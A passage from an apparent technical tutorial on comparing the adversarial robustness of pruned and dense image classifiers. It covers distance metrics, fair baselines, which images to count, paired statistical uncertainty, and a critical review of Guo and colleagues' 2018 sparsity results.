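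A norm is also a rough guide to how visible a change is. An L2 length of 1 on an MNIST digit can mean a change of 0.036 at each of the 784 pixels, which is a faint haze, or one pixel going from black to white. A change with a much larger norm can be hard to see. If a picture consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the full range. At MNIST size that is an L2 length of 28, but most people would hardly notice it. A 10% increase in the minimum distance after pruning therefore doesn't mean that the smallest successful attack has become 10% easier to see.

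The distances also depend on how the pixel values are scaled. Distances on a scale of 0 to 255 are 255 times those on a scale of 0 to 1 (except under L0, which only counts changes). For many networks, the software first divides each colour channel by its standard deviation. If that is 0.25 for every channel, distances measured after the division are four times as large. If the standard deviations differ, the division also changes the channels' relative weight, so no single factor converts the distances back.

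Resolution has a similar effect. Doubling the width and height of an image by repeating each pixel turns one changed pixel into four. The perturbation looks the same, but its L2 length doubles and its L1 and L0 sizes quadruple, while its L-infinity size doesn't change. This helps to explain the L2 budgets that Scionis and colleagues took from common practice, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an ImageNet image at the usual input size of 224 by 224 has 150,528. Spread evenly, the two budgets allow similar changes per value, about 0.009 and 0.008. These effects don't distort a comparison between a dense and a pruned network that take the same inputs, but comparing their distances with those in another paper is unsafe without checking the units.

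The data set limits how large the distances can be. If a network correctly classifies two images from different classes, their minimum distances can't add up to more than the distance between the images, because the predicted class must change somewhere on the line between them. So a distance of 0.1 may be large for one data set and small for another. In 2020, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* found customary budgets for many data sets but no published reasons for them.

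The minimum distance describes only the most damaging direction. For a linear classifier, it is also enough to predict the effect of random noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$ to the score, so if we ignore pixel limits, the chance of an error is $\Phi(-d_2/\sigma)$. For $d_2 = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The share of correct answers is $p_A = \Phi(d_2/\sigma)$, so the radius that smoothing certifies, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, equals $d_2$.

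In a deep network the boundary can bend, and then the minimum distance no longer determines the error rate under random noise. If a thin spike of another class reaches close to the image, the minimum distance is small, but random noise will almost never land in the spike. A network with a flat boundary at the same distance can make many more errors under noise. Pruning could therefore increase the minimum distance by removing such spikes, or decrease it by adding a few, with almost no effect on errors under noise in either case.

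Natural changes such as blur, rotation or different lighting are further still from what the distance measures, because they are usually large and their directions aren't chosen by an adversary. A slight change in brightness might shift all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1, which is a change of L2 length 2.8. That is about twice the median distance found by the attacks compared earlier for an ordinarily trained MNIST network, so the distance can't show whether the network would withstand it. Measuring a pruned network's robustness to noise or weather requires testing it on noisy or weather-affected images.

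### What to report

For a dense network and its pruned copies, a useful report contains:

- The robustness curves of all the networks on one plot, from a budget of zero to the point where the last curve reaches zero, or to a stated cap.
- The budgets at which the curves cross, with the robust accuracy there.
- The mean and the median, plus the 5th or 10th percentile. If the networks misclassify too many images for a low percentile to be above zero, it should be taken over the images that all of them classify correctly.
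- Ordinary test accuracy, and whether misclassified images count as zero or drop out of the averages. The same goes for images on which the attack failed, since a single infinite distance makes the mean infinite.
- Robust accuracy at the customary budget for the data set, so that readers can compare the result with older papers.
- The norm or norms, the pixel scale, the image size and any normalisation.
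- The attack or ensemble, its number of passes per image, and any certified lower bounds.
- The number of images and a margin of error. With 95 images, a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038, the 95% margin on the mean is about 0.008, or 11%, which could easily hide the effect of pruning.
- The distances for each image, as a file. Other researchers can then compute any summary the report left out, and can see which images moved.

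## Setting up a fair comparison between a pruned network and the full one

A pruned network differs from the dense network it came from in more than its missing weights. It has usually had extra training, sometimes with different settings or with adversarial examples, and it correctly classifies a slightly different set of test images. Each of these differences can change the measured distances as much as pruning does, so a fair comparison has to equalise them or measure their effects separately.

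### Which dense network to compare with

The full network is the right baseline for an engineer deciding whether to replace it with the pruned copy. But comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of fine-tuning. To separate them, the full network needs the same fine-tuning, with the same number of steps, learning-rate schedule and data. The simplest way to do this is to run the pruning code with the sparsity set to zero.

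Suppose the mean distance is 0.50 for the parent, 0.55 for the parent after extra training, and 0.53 for the pruned network. The pruned network is 6% more robust than the original parent but 4% less robust than the parent with equal training. The extra training produced the improvement, and pruning reduced it.

A pruned network can receive much more training than the full one. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) follows the common practice of repeating the entire original training schedule after every round of pruning. After five rounds, the pruned network has had six times as much training as the full network.

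Some parent networks also have room to improve. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) removed 10% of the filters from each of four ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, using three different rules to choose them. Ordinary accuracy rose in all 12 cases, by up to 5.2 percentage points. Vora and colleagues attribute this partly to the fine-tuning, but the parents might have gained as much from the same fine-tuning.

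Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, argue that fine-tuning matters more than the rule for choosing what to remove. They removed channels from several kinds of network, either at random or by one of four measures of importance, and fine-tuned the networks in the same way. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy and robust accuracy were similar whichever rule they used.

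One experiment also varied the learning-rate schedule. A step schedule cuts the rate sharply at intervals, while a cosine schedule lowers it smoothly. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD attacks for a ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, before and after pruning removed about 75% of the computation.

| Schedule | Dense | Pruned by magnitude | Pruned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 11.9% | 13.3% | 10.8% |
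| Cosine | 10.8% | 9.6% | 8.9% |

Changing the schedule shifts the magnitude-pruned network's robust accuracy by 3.7 points. Choosing channels by magnitude instead of at random shifts it by 2.5 points with the step schedule and 0.7 with the cosine schedule. Magnitude pruning appears to raise robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the step schedule and lower it by 1.2 with the cosine schedule. These are averages over three seeds with no stated spread, so neither change is strong evidence about pruning.

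Adversarial fine-tuning has a much larger effect. Bai and colleagues' method adds adversarial examples to the fine-tuning data and prunes less in the layers that matter most for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with about three quarters of its computation removed had 8.1% robust accuracy under PGD after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.6% with their method. The dense network had 10.1%, but it had no adversarial fine-tuning, so comparing it with the network pruned by their method mixes the effect of pruning with that of training on adversarial examples.

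A Tiny-ImageNet experiment suggests that the adversarial examples account for most of the gain. A pruned ResNet-50 went from 7.5% to 21.3% with adversarial fine-tuning alone, and to 25.3% with the full method, which also pruned slightly less of the network. The natural baseline would be a dense network with the same adversarial fine-tuning. *Adversarial Fine-tuning of Compressed Neural Networks for Joint Improvement of Robustness* (2024) comes closer to that comparison. It compares compressed networks with adversarially trained ones and reports comparable robustness on two data sets.

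Another possible baseline is a small dense network with as many weights as the pruned one, which helps show whether training the large network was worthwhile. The number of weights between two layers is proportional to the product of their widths, so matching 90% sparsity means shrinking each width to √0.1, or about 32%, of its original size. A layer of 64 filters becomes one of 20. After structured pruning, the small network can have the same shape as the pruned one and start from random weights.

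The small network needs enough training, because training from scratch usually takes more steps than fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues cite conflicting results on whether training from scratch or fine-tuning gives better accuracy. Zhuang Liu and co-authors (2018) found that pruned networks often did better when retrained from random weights, while Hao Li and co-authors (2016) found the reverse. For robustness, *Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study by Sehwag and co-authors in which a small robust network was less robust than a larger one compressed to the same size.

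### How much to prune, and how often to repeat it

Pruning can improve or harm a network, depending on how much is removed. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, removing less than half of the computation often improved performance slightly, while removing more than 60–70% reduced both accuracy and robust accuracy. A comparison should therefore include several sparsity levels, from mild pruning to past the point where accuracy starts to fall.

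Choosing a single pruning level by accuracy on ordinary test images is risky. Liebenwein and colleagues measured how much of a network they could prune before its accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, they could remove 98% of the weights when testing on ordinary images, but only 81% when testing on images altered by effects such as noise, blur and weather. For a wider residual network, the figures were 98% and 96%. These alterations aren't adversarial, but the results show that two networks that tolerate the same amount of pruning on ordinary images can tolerate very different amounts on altered ones.

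The comparison also needs to state whether the pruned fraction counts filters or weights. Removing half the filters in every layer leaves about a quarter of the weights between successive layers, because half the inputs and half the outputs are gone, so it is much closer to 75% weight sparsity than to 50%. File size is a poor substitute for either measure, because Vora and colleagues' saved networks shrank by about two thirds whether pruning removed 10% or 50% of the filters.

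Repeating the experiment with different random seeds guards against mistaking a quirk of one training run for an effect of pruning. Vora and colleagues' tables probably contain such a quirk. An unpruned MobileNet correctly classified 7.4% of a set of PGD examples. After filters were removed by a rule based on the geometric median, the figure was 18.3% with 10% of them gone and 4.6% with 20% gone. The corresponding figures for a DenseNet were 7.1%, 18.4% and 6.8%. Mild pruning may have helped, but a single unusual round of fine-tuning could also produce a sharp rise followed by a sharp fall, and only repeated runs could distinguish the two explanations.

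Each repeat should start from a separately trained parent network. Pruning one parent five times varies the fine-tuning but not the starting network, so the results apply only to that parent. Each parent also needs its own control run at zero sparsity.

### Attacking each network directly

Both networks should be tested with the same attack, using the same number of passes per image and settings tuned separately for each network. Checking the results for impossible values also helps. In one experiment by Bai and colleagues, a pruned ResNet-56 fine-tuned only on adversarial examples had 23.0% accuracy on ordinary images and 46.5% under PGD. True robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is always within the perturbation budget. The attack must therefore have missed many errors that a zero perturbation would have exposed.

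Some studies save computation by making adversarial examples for the dense network and testing them on the pruned one. This makes the pruned network look more robust than it is, because the examples are designed to cross the dense network's boundary. In the toy example from the start, the smallest perturbation that brings the class A image to the dense classifier's boundary is (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, −0.04), with a length of 0.200. Enlarging it by 2% takes the image across that boundary, but the pruned classifier with the adjusted offset still gives the image a score of 0.02 and classifies it as A. A perturbation of almost the same length (0.204), computed for the pruned classifier, would reach that classifier's boundary.

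Adversarial examples from a minimum-norm attack on the dense network are especially unsuitable for testing the pruned one. They lie just past the dense network's decision boundary, so even a tiny shift in the boundary can make them fail. Examples from a fixed-budget attack usually lie further past the boundary and transfer better.

Transferred examples do suit one practical question, whether an adversary who has only the public parent can fool a private pruned copy. Vora and colleagues set out to study this situation, using seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and concluded that pruning did not undermine robustness. On CIFAR-10, networks pruned by removing the filters with the smallest L2 norm classified 4% to 8% of the PGD examples correctly, and their parents 7% to 8%.

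These results are weak evidence about the minimum distance, because the pruned networks may have adversarial examples of their own much closer to the images. The budget is also too large to show a difference between the networks, since nearly all the PGD examples succeed on both. Vora and colleagues also don't make clear whether they tested each parent on examples made for that parent or for a separately trained substitute. If the parents were tested on their own examples and the pruned networks on transferred ones, the test was harder for the parents.

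Transferred examples are still useful as an extra check in a direct comparison. After attacking both networks, one can try each network's adversarial examples on the other, restart the attack from any that succeed, and keep the smallest perturbation found.

### Which images to count

Pruning usually changes which images a network gets right, and the comparison of average distances can depend on how the average treats them. Take five images with these minimum distances:

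| Network | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Pruned | 0 (misclassified) | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

There are three common ways to average them:

| Images in the average | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| All five, with the error as zero | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The four that both networks classify correctly | 0.7375 | 0.75 |
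| Those that each network classifies correctly | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The same distances can make the pruned network look equal to the dense one, 2% better or 25% better, depending on how they are averaged. The 25% lead is misleading because the pruned network misclassified its most vulnerable image, which removed that image from its own average but not from the dense network's.

Counting errors as zero is the best choice for an overall comparison, because it scores both networks on every test image. If a study reports only the average over correctly classified images, multiplying it by the accuracy on the same test images gives the average with errors counted as zero, as in the earlier example of adversarial training. Here that is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

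Using only the images that both networks classify correctly is a better way to find out whether pruning moved the boundary closer to them or further away. But this leaves out the images that pruning harmed most, which the full network classifies correctly and the pruned one does not. If a study requires all its networks to be correct, adding one very sparse network also removes many difficult images and can raise the average smallest perturbation for all the others, so it is safer to compare each pruned network with its parent separately.

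Attacks are usually run first on the images that the dense network classifies correctly. Restricting the comparison to those images biases it against the pruned network, because it includes the images that pruning caused the network to misclassify but leaves out the ones that pruning corrected. In Piras and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 pruned to 90% sparsity was more accurate than the dense network, with 80.8% against 79.4%. On the images that the dense network classified correctly, the pruned network's accuracy was 95.3%, while the dense network's was necessarily 100%.

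### The images that change sides

Piras and colleagues looked at which images change sides when a network is pruned. They used three methods for pruning networks trained to resist attacks, with two networks for each method and two sparsity levels, 90% and 95%. They also re-evaluated the 12 pruned networks with AutoAttack, but the analysis of individual images used only ordinary predictions and distances in the dense networks. It divided the CIFAR-10 test images into four groups:

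- Both networks are right. This group held 69% to 82% of the images, depending on the network.
- The dense network is right and the pruned one wrong. These newly misclassified images made up 3.2% to 6.0%.
- The dense network is wrong and the pruned one right. These newly corrected images made up 1.1% to 5.0%.
- Both networks are wrong, for 11% to 21% of the images.

The change in accuracy is the share of images that pruning corrects minus the share it makes wrong, so it can be small even when many images are affected. For the ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, 5.0% of the images became right and 3.7% became wrong. Accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, although 8.7% of the images changed between right and wrong.

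Piras and colleagues then ran FMN on each dense network to estimate every image's distance from the network's decision boundary. For images the network already misclassified, they measured the smallest perturbation that changed the wrong prediction and gave the distance a negative sign.

The comparison between groups used the area under the curve (AUC), a statistic from signal detection that is unrelated to the area under a robustness curve. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image from the first group is closer to the boundary than a randomly chosen image from the second. A value of 0.5 means that distance doesn't distinguish the groups, and 1 means that every image in the first group is closer.

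The AUC ranged from 0.894 to 0.955 for separating newly misclassified images from those that both networks got right, and from 0.639 to 0.796 for separating newly corrected images from those that both got wrong. The newly misclassified images were therefore mostly already close to the dense network's boundary. The pattern is weaker for corrected images, perhaps because crossing the boundary nearest to a misclassified image often leads to another wrong class.

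The choice of images matters in practice, because restricting a comparison to images that both networks classify correctly mainly removes images with small distances. The pruned network with the most newly misclassified images is a VGG-16 at 95% sparsity. For this network, the restriction removes 8% of the images that its unpruned parent classifies correctly. If the average distance of those images is half the parent's overall average, removing them raises the parent's average by about 4%.

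Most images near the boundary may well stay correctly classified despite the high AUC values, because AUC compares pairs of images and newly misclassified ones are rare. Piras and colleagues suggest using the distances to give images near the boundary more weight in training, which would help even if one can't predict exactly which ones will fail.

How much pruning contributes to the pattern is less clear. Almost any small change to a network moves its boundary a little, and the images closest to the boundary are the first to change sides. Fine-tuning a dense network without pruning it would have the same effect. Piras and colleagues don't describe a control of this kind, so their results don't separate the effects of removing weights from those of retraining.

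A suitable control would fine-tune the parent in the same way without pruning it, then count the images that cross the decision boundary and compute the same AUC values. If 4% became wrong after pruning and 3% became wrong after fine-tuning alone, pruning would account for only about one percentage point. If the AUC values were also the same, closeness to the boundary would explain errors after any retraining, not just after pruning.

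The study also has no distances for the pruned networks, so it can't show whether the boundary moved closer to the images that both networks classify correctly, which make up most of the test set. Testing this requires running the same attack on both networks and comparing the distances image by image.

### How closely a pruned network follows its parent

Liebenwein and colleagues included a useful reference point, a separately trained dense network of the same design. They pruned a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 to several sparsities between 15% and 94%. They then added random noise to 1,000 test images, limiting the change to each pixel, and repeated this 100 times. For each noise level, they counted how often the unpruned parent gave the same answer as the pruned networks and as the separately trained one.

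The pruned networks agreed with their parent more often than the separate network did, although the agreement weakened with more pruning. They also relied on similar parts of the image to the parent. When Liebenwein and colleagues kept only the 10% of pixels that the parent relied on most, the pruned networks, unlike the separate network, could still classify the images with confidence. The similarity disappeared at 98% sparsity, where the pruned network had lost accuracy.

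Liebenwein and colleagues infer from the noise test that the two networks' decision boundaries stay close. That is plausible for most of the boundary, but random noise can miss the thin spikes described earlier, so the minimum distances may still differ.

A guarantee has to cover every perturbation in the ball around the image, including the worst. Li and colleagues prove one in their 2026 paper on verification. Let f be the dense network's logits, g the pruned network's, and m the logit gap. Suppose that no logit differs by more than τ between the two networks for any L-infinity perturbation of size up to ε. Then

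$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \;\ge\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m\big(g(x+\delta)\big) - 2\tau .$$

The factor of two comes from the worst case, in which the correct class scores τ lower in the dense network than in the pruned one and a rival class scores τ higher. If the pruned network's gap stays above 2τ throughout the ball, the dense network's gap stays positive, so the dense network has no adversarial example in the ball.

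Suppose a verifier proves that the pruned network's gap is at least 1.2 everywhere in the ball. With τ = 0.5, the dense network's gap is at least 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, so the dense network is safe too. With τ = 0.7, the bound is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the dense network may or may not be safe, and one has to verify it directly. If the pruned network's smallest gap is −2τ or lower, the dense network has an adversarial example in the ball.

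The argument also works with the networks swapped, so a large enough gap in the dense network proves the pruned one safe. Either way, ε is a certified lower bound on the minimum distance of both networks. This bound can serve as the lower end of an interval for a network that is too large to verify directly, but it doesn't show which network has the larger minimum distance.

The difficulty is proving a small enough τ. Li and colleagues give a formula that follows the error from layer to layer:

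$$\tau \le \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{j=l+1}^{L}\|W'_j\|\Big)\,\|W_l-W'_l\|\,H_{l-1}.$$

Here $W_l$ and $W'_l$ are the weights of layer $l$ in the dense and pruned networks, and $H_{l-1}$ is the largest absolute value that any input to the layer can take in the ball. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one unit.

In one example, pruning a network with one hidden layer removes weights whose absolute values sum to at most 0.02 at each hidden unit and at most 0.03 at each logit. Pixels are at most 1, so no hidden value changes by more than 0.02. If the absolute weights leading into each logit sum to 10, this changes a logit by up to 0.2. With hidden values of up to 4, the weights removed at the logit add up to 0.12 to that change. So τ is at most 0.32, and the pruned network's gap has to stay above twice that, 0.64.

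In a deeper network, the bound quickly becomes too large to use, because every further layer whose weights sum to 10 multiplies the earlier errors by 10. Fine-tuning makes this worse, because the formula counts every changed weight, not just those that pruning set to zero. The formula also assumes that the offsets stay the same, so changes to them would need another term.

The theorem also depends on the scale of the outputs. If every logit in the pruned network is half the corresponding logit in the dense one, the two networks always give the same answers, but the pruned gap can never exceed 2τ. Doubling the pruned network's logits before the comparison solves this, since τ is then zero. For networks that differ in less regular ways, one could look for the scale that makes τ smallest. Li and colleagues' experiments concern other parts of their framework, so they don't show how often the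 theorem gives a conclusive result in practice.

### Paired differences and their uncertainty

Since both networks face the same images, the best basis for comparison is the difference at each one:

$$\Delta_i = d_i^{\text{pruned}} - d_i^{\text{dense}} .$$

The mean of these differences is simply the difference between the two means, but its uncertainty is usually much smaller than the means alone suggest. Images vary greatly in their distances, and an image that is far from the boundary in one network tends to be far from it in the other. Subtraction removes this shared variation. With standard deviations $s_d$ and $s_p$ for the two sets of distances and a correlation of r between them, the variance of the differences is

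$$s_\Delta^2 = s_d^2 + s_p^2 - 2r\,s_d s_p ,$$

and the standard error of the mean difference is $s_\Delta/\sqrt n$.

In the five-image example, the differences are −0.05, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so their mean is zero, with a standard error of 0.022. Treating the two sets of distances as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.296, which is 13 times as large. Five images are far too few for a real study, but pairing reduces the standard error in the same way with a thousand.

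The network mentioned earlier gives a more realistic case. Its distances over 95 images had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. If a pruned copy's distances have the same spread and are uncorrelated with the full network's, the 95% margin on the difference in means is 0.011, or 15% of the full network's mean. With a correlation of 0.9, the margin is 0.0034, or 5%, and reducing it to 2% would take about 540 images.

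The same idea applies to robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The four groups of Piras and colleagues can still be used if "right" means that a network classifies the image correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in robust accuracy. At a budget of zero, the ResNet-18 gained 1.3 points of accuracy over 10,000 images. The 95% margin on that gain is 0.6 points when calculated from the images on which the two networks differed, and 1.1 points if the networks are treated as having been tested on different images.

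The measured percentage change in distance can depend on which mean is used. Among the four images that both networks classify correctly in the example, the mean distance rises by 1.7% after pruning. The ratios of pruned to dense distance are 0.83, 1.00, 1.06 and 1.04, and their geometric mean is 0.98, a fall of 2%. The results differ because the plain mean gives more weight to images with large distances, while the geometric mean gives the same percentage change equal weight at every image. The geometric mean works only when no distance is zero, which excludes misclassified images, so a study that uses it also has to report the images that only one network classifies correctly.

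A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in medians, percentiles and the budget at which two curves cross, for which there is no equally simple formula. It resamples the images with replacement, keeping both networks' distances for each image together, then recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval, which doesn't account for attack error.

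Testing on more images does not account for the variation between training runs. Ten thousand images are enough to establish very precisely that one pruned network differs from its parent, but not that pruning usually has this effect. To establish that, one calculates the mean paired difference for each parent and its pruned copy, then treats those means as the data.

Suppose three parent networks give mean differences of 0.03, −0.01 and 0.01, each with a margin of 0.003 from the sampling of images. Each result looks conclusive on its own. Their average is 0.01, but with three values the 95% margin is 0.05, so pruning could either raise or lower robustness. Five parents with the same spread would reduce the margin to 0.025, whereas testing more images on the original three would hardly change the margin of 0.05.

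## A comparison by average distance: Guo and colleagues, 2018

In 2018, Guo and colleagues compared dense networks with pruned copies by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They trained all the networks without adversarial examples. They concluded that moderate pruning makes deep networks more robust and that extreme pruning makes them less robust. Their paper, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, also gives a mathematical argument for the benefit.

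### The two metrics

The first metric, r₂, is the mean L2 distance over the n test images:

$$r_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ is correctly classified}]\; d_2(x_i).$$

Guo and colleagues computed the distances with DeepFool, and a second set with Carlini and Wagner's penalty method. They describe r₂ as omitting misclassified images, but in their formula these images contribute zero to the average, which makes r₂ the area under the L2 robustness curve. Excluding them from the average would raise r₂ by only about 2% for a network with 98% accuracy.

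The other metric, r∞, is a robust accuracy, although its notation matches that of r₂. It is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the fast gradient sign method has changed every pixel by ε = 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. Because this one-step attack can miss adversarial examples, r∞ is an upper bound on the L-infinity curve at that ε. If r₂ and r∞ give different results for a pruned network, the cause could be the norm, the strength of the attack, or the difference between an average distance and accuracy at a single budget.

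### What sparsity does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, r₂ follows from the distance formula. Suppose classes A and B are equally common and the classifier gets a share t of each right. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average correctly classified image of each class. The distance of an image is its score, without the sign, divided by $\|w\|_2$. Averaging over both classes gives

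$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{t}{2}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the weight vector and the difference between the average images. The offset cancels, because it adds as much to the distances of one class as it takes from those of the other. For a given accuracy and given average images, r₂ depends only on the direction of the weights. It is largest when they point along $\mu_A-\mu_B$, which usually has few zeros, so there is no general reason for pruning to help.

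The result for r∞ is different. The one-step attack lowers the correct class's lead by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and an image survives if its lead is larger than that. By Markov's inequality, the share of images whose distance exceeds ε is at most the mean distance divided by ε, which gives

$$r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

The right-hand side is the mean L-infinity distance divided by ε. It rises when the L1 norm of the weights falls by a larger factor than $w^\top(\mu_A-\mu_B)$ does. Sparse vectors have a small L1 norm for their Euclidean length, so this bound favours them.

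The toy classifier with weights (4, −2, 2, 1) shows the two effects together. Suppose the average images differ by (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1), which points in the same direction as the weights, and that adjusting the offset after pruning keeps every image on the correct side of the boundary.

| Weights | Mean L2 distance | Mean L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −2, 2, 1) | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| (4, −2, 2, 0) | 0.245 | 0.150 |
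| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Pruning shortens the average L2 distance and lengthens the average L-infinity distance. The L2 result depends on the starting values of the dense weights. For the two toy images used earlier, removing the fourth weight and adjusting the offset raised the mean L2 distance slightly, because the images don't differ at the fourth pixel and the weight there only added sensitivity.

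The bound on r∞ is weak evidence about the value of r∞. At ε = 0.1, the bound exceeds 100% in all three rows, so it excludes no possible value. Even a bound below 100% only limits how high r∞ can be, and the mean distance can rise while the distances of more images fall below ε, as in the earlier five-image example.

Guo and colleagues extend the result to several classes by subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weight vector, which does not change the classifier's decisions. Both formulas then become upper bounds and need two further assumptions, that the one-step attack does more damage than a simpler perturbation and that it never corrects a misclassification.

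Guo and colleagues tested the linear theory on MNIST with the pruning procedure they used throughout the study. They trained ten reference models from different random starts, set the smallest third of each model's remaining weights to zero, retrained it, and repeated this 16 times. After five rounds 87% of the weights are gone, and after ten, 98%. They report a final sparsity of 99.74%, which leaves two of the classifier's 784 weights.

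The results match the formulas. The sparse linear classifiers had higher r∞, while r₂ stayed about the same or fell slightly, and it began to fall well before accuracy did. When the task was to distinguish the digit 1 from 7, the first round of pruning lowered r₂ from 2.0103 to 2.0009 under DeepFool and from 2.3151 to 2.3061 under the penalty method. Each drop is less than half a per cent but about four times the variation that Guo and colleagues report between models. The penalty method gives larger distances, probably because it keeps pixel values within their limits and the linear formula does not.

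### The argument for deep networks

In a deep network, no single weight vector determines the distance. Guo and colleagues use the local Lipschitz constant instead, which is the fastest rate at which a logit gap can change per unit of perturbation within a radius R of the image. This is the rate that the CLEVER score estimates by sampling gradients. Weng and co-authors, who proposed that score, had proved that the answer can't change for any perturbation up to size

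$$\gamma = \min\left\{\min_{k\neq y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_k(x)}{L_k},\; R\right\},$$

where $L_k$ is the constant for the gap between the correct class y and class k. For a linear classifier, $L_k$ is the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights, and γ is the exact distance if R is large enough.

A smaller $L_k$ gives a larger γ if the gap stays the same, so the next step is to connect $L_k$ to the weights. For a ReLU network with d layers,

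$$L_k \le \|w_y-w_k\|_q\;\sup_{x'}\;\prod_{j=1}^{d-1}\|D_j(x')\|_p\,\|W_j\|_p .$$

Here $W_j$ contains the weights of hidden layer j, $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the output weights of the two classes, and x′ ranges over the ball of radius R. The diagonal matrix $D_j(x')$ has a 1 for every unit that is on at x′ and a 0 for every unit that is off.

The main theorem then treats pruning as a lottery. Each weight in hidden layer j disappears with probability $\alpha_j$, independently of the others. Guo and colleagues prove that, averaged over the possible outcomes,

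$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \le c\,\bigl(1-\eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{d-1};x)\bigr),$$

where c depends only on the weights before removal and η grows with every $\alpha_j$. They infer that if a network has more weights than it needs, a suitably higher sparsity implies a larger γ and greater robustness. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) later used the same bound to argue for sparsity.

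### Why the theorem doesn't settle the question

The improvement in the bound is tiny at realistic sparsities. The norm of $D_j$ is 1 unless every unit in the layer is off, in which case it is 0. According to the proof sketch, η comes from the chance that the whole last hidden layer is off. LeNet-300-100 has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. If it is 90% sparse and half the units in its first hidden layer are off, each possible connection to a unit in the second carries no signal with probability 0.95, because pruning has removed the connection or the unit it comes from is off. The chance that all 300 connections to one unit carry no signal is about 2 in 10 million, and the chance that this happens for all 100 units is about $10^{-668}$.

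A unit can also be off because its inputs add up to a negative number. But even if each unit were off half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 were off would be about $10^{-30}$. When the whole last hidden layer is off, every class gets a logit of zero, because the analysis leaves out offsets. The logit gap is then zero too, so the network can't classify anything when the event that lowers the bound on $L_k$ occurs.

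A better bound on $L_k$ would still give only a lower bound on the minimum distance, and that lower bound can rise while the distance falls. Suppose the dense network has a gap of 3 and a bound of 15 on $L_k$, and pruning lowers the bound to 10 without changing the gap. The guaranteed distance rises from 3/15 = 0.2 to 3/10 = 0.3, but the minimum distance could still fall from 0.9 to 0.6, because both values are above their guarantees.

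Pruning can also shrink the logit gap. If we remove 90% of the weights of a large linear classifier without an offset, at random and without retraining, the average score falls to 10% of its original value, but the length of the weight vector falls only to about √0.1, or 32%. The distance is the score divided by this length, so it falls to roughly a third, even though the classifier is much less sensitive.

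Rescaling causes a similar problem, because halving all the output weights halves the Lipschitz constant without changing any distance. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) note more generally that arbitrary rescaling of the weights removes any direct link between a network's compressibility and its Lipschitz constant. They therefore separate the overall size of the weights from how that size is distributed. They also call the product of layer norms overly pessimistic, because it treats the most sensitive directions of successive layers as perfectly aligned and ignores the ReLUs between them.

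The theorem describes a different procedure from the one in the experiments. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so the norms fall much less than under random removal. In the toy classifier, removing one weight in four this way shortens the weight vector by only 2%. Retraining then changes the surviving weights, so the constant c differs between the dense and the pruned network, and the theorem doesn't limit the difference. If the surviving weights grow during retraining, the bound on $L_k$ can be higher after pruning than before.

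A conference reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper doubted the proof because robustness in the experiments dropped sharply beyond a certain sparsity. The drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which bounds only the sensitivity of the logit gap, not the gap's size. But the theorem therefore can't be used to predict where the drop begins, or whether robustness rises at all before it. The reviewer also objected that the experiments didn't use the bounds. The evidence that pruning helps has to come from the measurements.

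### Pruning four deep networks

Guo and colleagues repeated the pruning procedure on four kinds of deep network, again with ten reference models for each kind. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, and a fully connected layer links every input to every unit.

| Network | Data | Layers with weights | Average accuracy before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 3 fully connected | 98.20% |
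| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 99.11% |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 12 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 93.01% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 31 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 92.89% |

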